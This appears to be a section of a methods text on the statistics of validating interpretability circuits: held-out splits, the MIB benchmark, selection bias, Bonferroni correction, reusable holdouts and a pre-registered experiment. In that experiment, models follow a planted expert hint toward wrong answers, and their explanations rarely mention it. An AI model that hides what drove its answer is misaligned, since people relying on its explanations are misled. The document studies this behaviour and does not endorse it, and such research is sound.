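A circuit search has many opportunities to fit chance features of its discovery prompts. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections mattered, and their average scores differed from zero only by chance. About 325 would still score more than 2.3 standard errors above zero. A search that kept the top 1% would select these connections, and they would appear to help on the discovery prompts but not on new ones. In a real search, some connections do matter, but some borderline ones are still selected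 by chance. A hand-written explanation with few adjustable parts has fewer opportunities to fit chance features.

Randomly splitting prompts from one template produces a test set that is not very independent of the discovery set. If 200 discovery prompts take their objects at random from a list of 20, the chance that a particular object never appears is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%. The test prompts will recombine names and objects from the discovery prompts in the same sentence template.

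*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for interpretability methods that separates these sources of overlap. It has a training split for finding circuits, a validation split for tuning the method, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set for ranking. Researchers submit their circuits to a server and never see the private items.

| Task | Discovery | Tuning | Public test | Private test |
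|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Easier science questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For the Mary and John task, each split has its own templates, names, places and objects, so the private score gives evidence about new sentence structures that a random split could not. But the dataset has only 43 templates, and dividing them evenly would leave about 11 for the private test. If the within-template correlation is 0.1, the 1,000 private prompts give about as much information as 100 independent ones. The public splits also share some templates and names with the original dataset for the task, so anyone who developed a method on that dataset has already seen some of the public material.

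A random split of arithmetic prompts can put the same sum in both the discovery and test sets. Mueller and colleagues write each sum in six ways, such as "What is 13 plus 25?" and "13 + 25 =". If a researcher split these prompts at random and used 80% for discovery, about 99.97% of the test prompts would have another version of the same sum in the discovery set. To test the circuit on new sums, she would have to put all six versions of each sum in the same set.

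Few studies seem to have measured the gap between a circuit's faithfulness on its discovery prompts and on new prompts. There is some indirect evidence that the gap matters. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition that used MIB, reports that methods that combined several searches or removed components with unstable contributions did particularly well. This would make sense if ordinary searches include components that happen to help on the discovery sample. The gap can be larger when the new prompts are of a different kind. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Reporting both scores for each circuit would take little extra computation.

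### Choosing the best of several explanations

Even items that played no part in finding the explanations stop being held out once a researcher uses them to choose among those explanations. Suppose she has 20 candidate circuits that each agree with the model on exactly 90% of the population, and she scores each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100}$, or 3.0 points. The largest of 20 independent standard normal values is 1.87 on average, so the best score will be about $1.87 \times 3.0 = 5.6$ points too high, and she will typically report about 95 or 96% agreement for a circuit whose true rate is 90%.

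An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly smaller bias of 5.2 points. The next table uses the normal approximation.

| Candidates | Bias of the best score, 100 items | Bias, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |

These figures assume that the candidates' scores are independent. Circuits tested on the same items tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the best of 20 circuits would appear about 4.0 points better than it is.

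Asiaee lists selection among many candidate circuits as one of four statistical problems in evaluating explanations. A researcher who tries several search methods, circuit sizes and forms of ablation can quickly accumulate twenty candidates. Mueller and colleagues avoid selecting a circuit size by scoring each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combining the scores.

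#### Bonferroni correction and an untouched split

Selection also increases the number of false claims. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level would support a claim of more than 90% agreement if the circuit and the model disagreed on at most four of the 100 items. A single circuit with a true agreement rate of 90% passes 2.4% of the time, but with 20 such circuits, the chance that at least one passes is 38% if their results are independent.

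The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, each test uses a level of 5%/20, or 0.25%. A circuit then passes only if it has at most two disagreements, and the chance of any false pass falls to 3.8%. The correction works whether or not the candidates' scores are correlated, because the chance that at least one test gives a false pass never exceeds the sum of the tests' separate chances.

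If an explanation never disagrees with the model on the held-out items, showing that its failure rate is below 5% takes 59 items when it is the only candidate and 117 when it is one of 20. The number roughly doubles because testing 20 candidates lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which is the square of 0.05.

The alternative is to choose the winner on one set of items and test it on another, untouched set. The final test needs no correction, because the researcher tests only one explanation. With 200 held-out items, she could choose on 100 and test on the other 100. If the winner had no disagreements in the final test, she could claim at least 97.0% agreement with 95% confidence. Scoring all 20 candidates on all 200 items with a Bonferroni correction would give the same guarantee for any candidate without a disagreement. The split gives a stronger guarantee than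 the correction only when there are more than 20 candidates, but it also doesn't require her to know how many she informally tried and dropped.

### Reusing a test set

The Bonferroni calculation assumes that the researcher lists her candidates in advance. But she may test a circuit, see it fail, revise it and test it again on the same items. Each revision can depend on the test data, so a correction based on the number of candidates she tested is too small.

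In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* for this situation. The researcher never sees the held-out items. She submits each explanation to a program, which does the following:

1. It scores the explanation on the discovery set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns only the discovery score.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
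4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold. When the scores are close, the researcher learns almost nothing about the held-out items, so she can hardly tailor later explanations to them. The noise in the other answers limits how much any single item can influence her.

With high probability, every answer is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the population value until the budget runs out. The number of items this takes grows with $1/\tau^2$, with the logarithm of the number of questions and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of the budget. Asking many questions therefore adds little to the number of items needed, provided that few of the questions reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are far too large for the guarantee to be useful with a few hundred items.

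A related method from the same work returns only "pass" or "fail", which makes it easier to calculate how many held-out items are needed. Suppose an explanation passes only if it never disagrees with the model on those items. The researcher's next candidate can depend on the held-out items only through the earlier results, so the number of candidates she could ever test is at most the number of possible sequences of passes and fails. She can apply the Bonferroni correction to that number. The table shows how many items she needs to claim with 95% confidence that every explanation that passed has a failure rate below 5%.

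| Procedure | Candidates she could test | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, tested once | 1 | 59 |
| 20 explanations listed in advance | 20 | 117 |
| Up to 20 rounds of revision, stopping at the second fail | 210 | 163 |
| Up to 20 rounds of revision, any number of fails | 1,048,575 | 329 |

Using new items for each of 20 rounds would take $20 \times 117 = 2{,}340$ items for the same guarantee. Reusing one set takes far fewer, but the guarantee holds only if she learns nothing except whether each explanation passed. If she looks at the failed items to improve the circuit, she can build the next version around them, and the count no longer applies. She should inspect failures on the discovery set instead.

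### A design fixed in advance

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a worked example of a test that nobody could adjust after seeing the result. The experiment examines what happens inside a language model when it explains an answer it has already given. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the wrong option it named by 64 to 68 points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

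Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models nevertheless used the expert's opinion internally when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's internal state that encoded which option the expert had named, edited the state along that direction, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at the start of the explanation. The control was a direction found by the same procedure using shuffled labels.

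The 2,116 questions were divided into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for the final test. A fixed function of each question's identifier determined its split, so nobody could choose which questions went where. Simulations showed that the test needed at least 154 usable items. Because 12.5% of the development items had been unusable, the sample for the first model needed $154/0.875 = 176$ items, which Eftekharizadeh rounded up to 200. Of these, 194 were usable. If there had been fewer than 154, the plan was to report the shortfall and not add items.

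The plan also fixed what would count as a positive result before anyone read the test split:

- The interval for the edit's effect had to exclude zero.
- The control's effect had to be less than half as large, using the upper end of a 95% interval for the ratio.
- The control's effect had to be at most 10% of the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion.

The software enforced part of the plan by refusing to repeat a completed test run.

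None of the three main models met the criteria. In a fourth, smaller model, erasing the encoded opinion had a positive effect on the selection split, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test split, the estimate was slightly negative and its interval included zero. A researcher who had only the selection split might have reported a false positive.

Another kind of edit, which replaced the encoded opinion with a different one, did pass in the fourth model. Testing two kinds of edit in four models gave eight chances for a lucky result, and the plan did not correct for this. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the reported interval implies a p-value of about 0.0008, which a Bonferroni correction for eight tests would raise to about 0.006. The corrected p-value for the misleading selection result would be about 0.2.

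The pass has a different weakness, because the edit was about three times as large as the edits along the shuffled-label direction and about twelve times as large as those along a second control direction. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this imbalance without changing the criteria. Fixing the analysis in advance prevented a convenient reinterpretation but could not correct the imbalance. Every subtask also appears in all three splits, so the results apply to new questions from the same subtasks but not necessarily to new kinds of question.

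### Splitting a task that has only 200 items

A researcher can generate millions of Mary and John prompts, but some tasks have only 200 items. On those tasks, every item used for discovery is unavailable for the test. The next table shows this trade-off for a circuit search in which the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts equals its mean, which is roughly what Méloux and colleagues found. It assumes that the items are independent and that the researcher does not select between candidates.

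| Discovery items | Test items | Standard error of a connection's score | Agreement supported by a test without disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 14% of its mean | At least 98.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | At least 97.0% |
| 150 | 50 | 8% | At least 94.2% |

Using 150 discovery items instead of 100 makes the search only slightly less noisy but nearly doubles the smallest failure rate that the test can rule out. An even split seems a reasonable default for an automated search. For a hand-written explanation with few adjustable parts, 50 discovery items may be plenty.

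A third split for tuning is hard to fit into a small dataset. The colour questions in MIB have 260 items, divided into 110, 50, 50 and 50. If a researcher used the 50 tuning items to choose among 20 candidates that all had a true agreement rate of 90%, the winner's measured agreement would be about 7.9 points too high. The final test would reveal the true rate, but the choice would still be close to random. It would be better to settle the search method and circuit size on a similar task with plenty of data, and keep the colour questions for discovery and one final test.

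*Cross-validation* uses every item both to find circuits and to test them. The researcher divides the 200 items into five groups of 40, finds a circuit on four of the groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has served as the test. She gets 200 test results, none from a circuit fitted to the item it was tested on. But the results come from five circuits, so they measure how well the search method works with 160 discovery items and do not validate any one circuit, including a final one found on all 200 items. The five searches also share most of their data, so the usual formulas give error bars that are somewhat too narrow.

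If the 200 items come from eight templates and the claim covers new templates, no template should appear on both sides of the split. Splitting the templates evenly leaves only four for the test, which is too few, so the researcher has to write more templates or narrow the claim.
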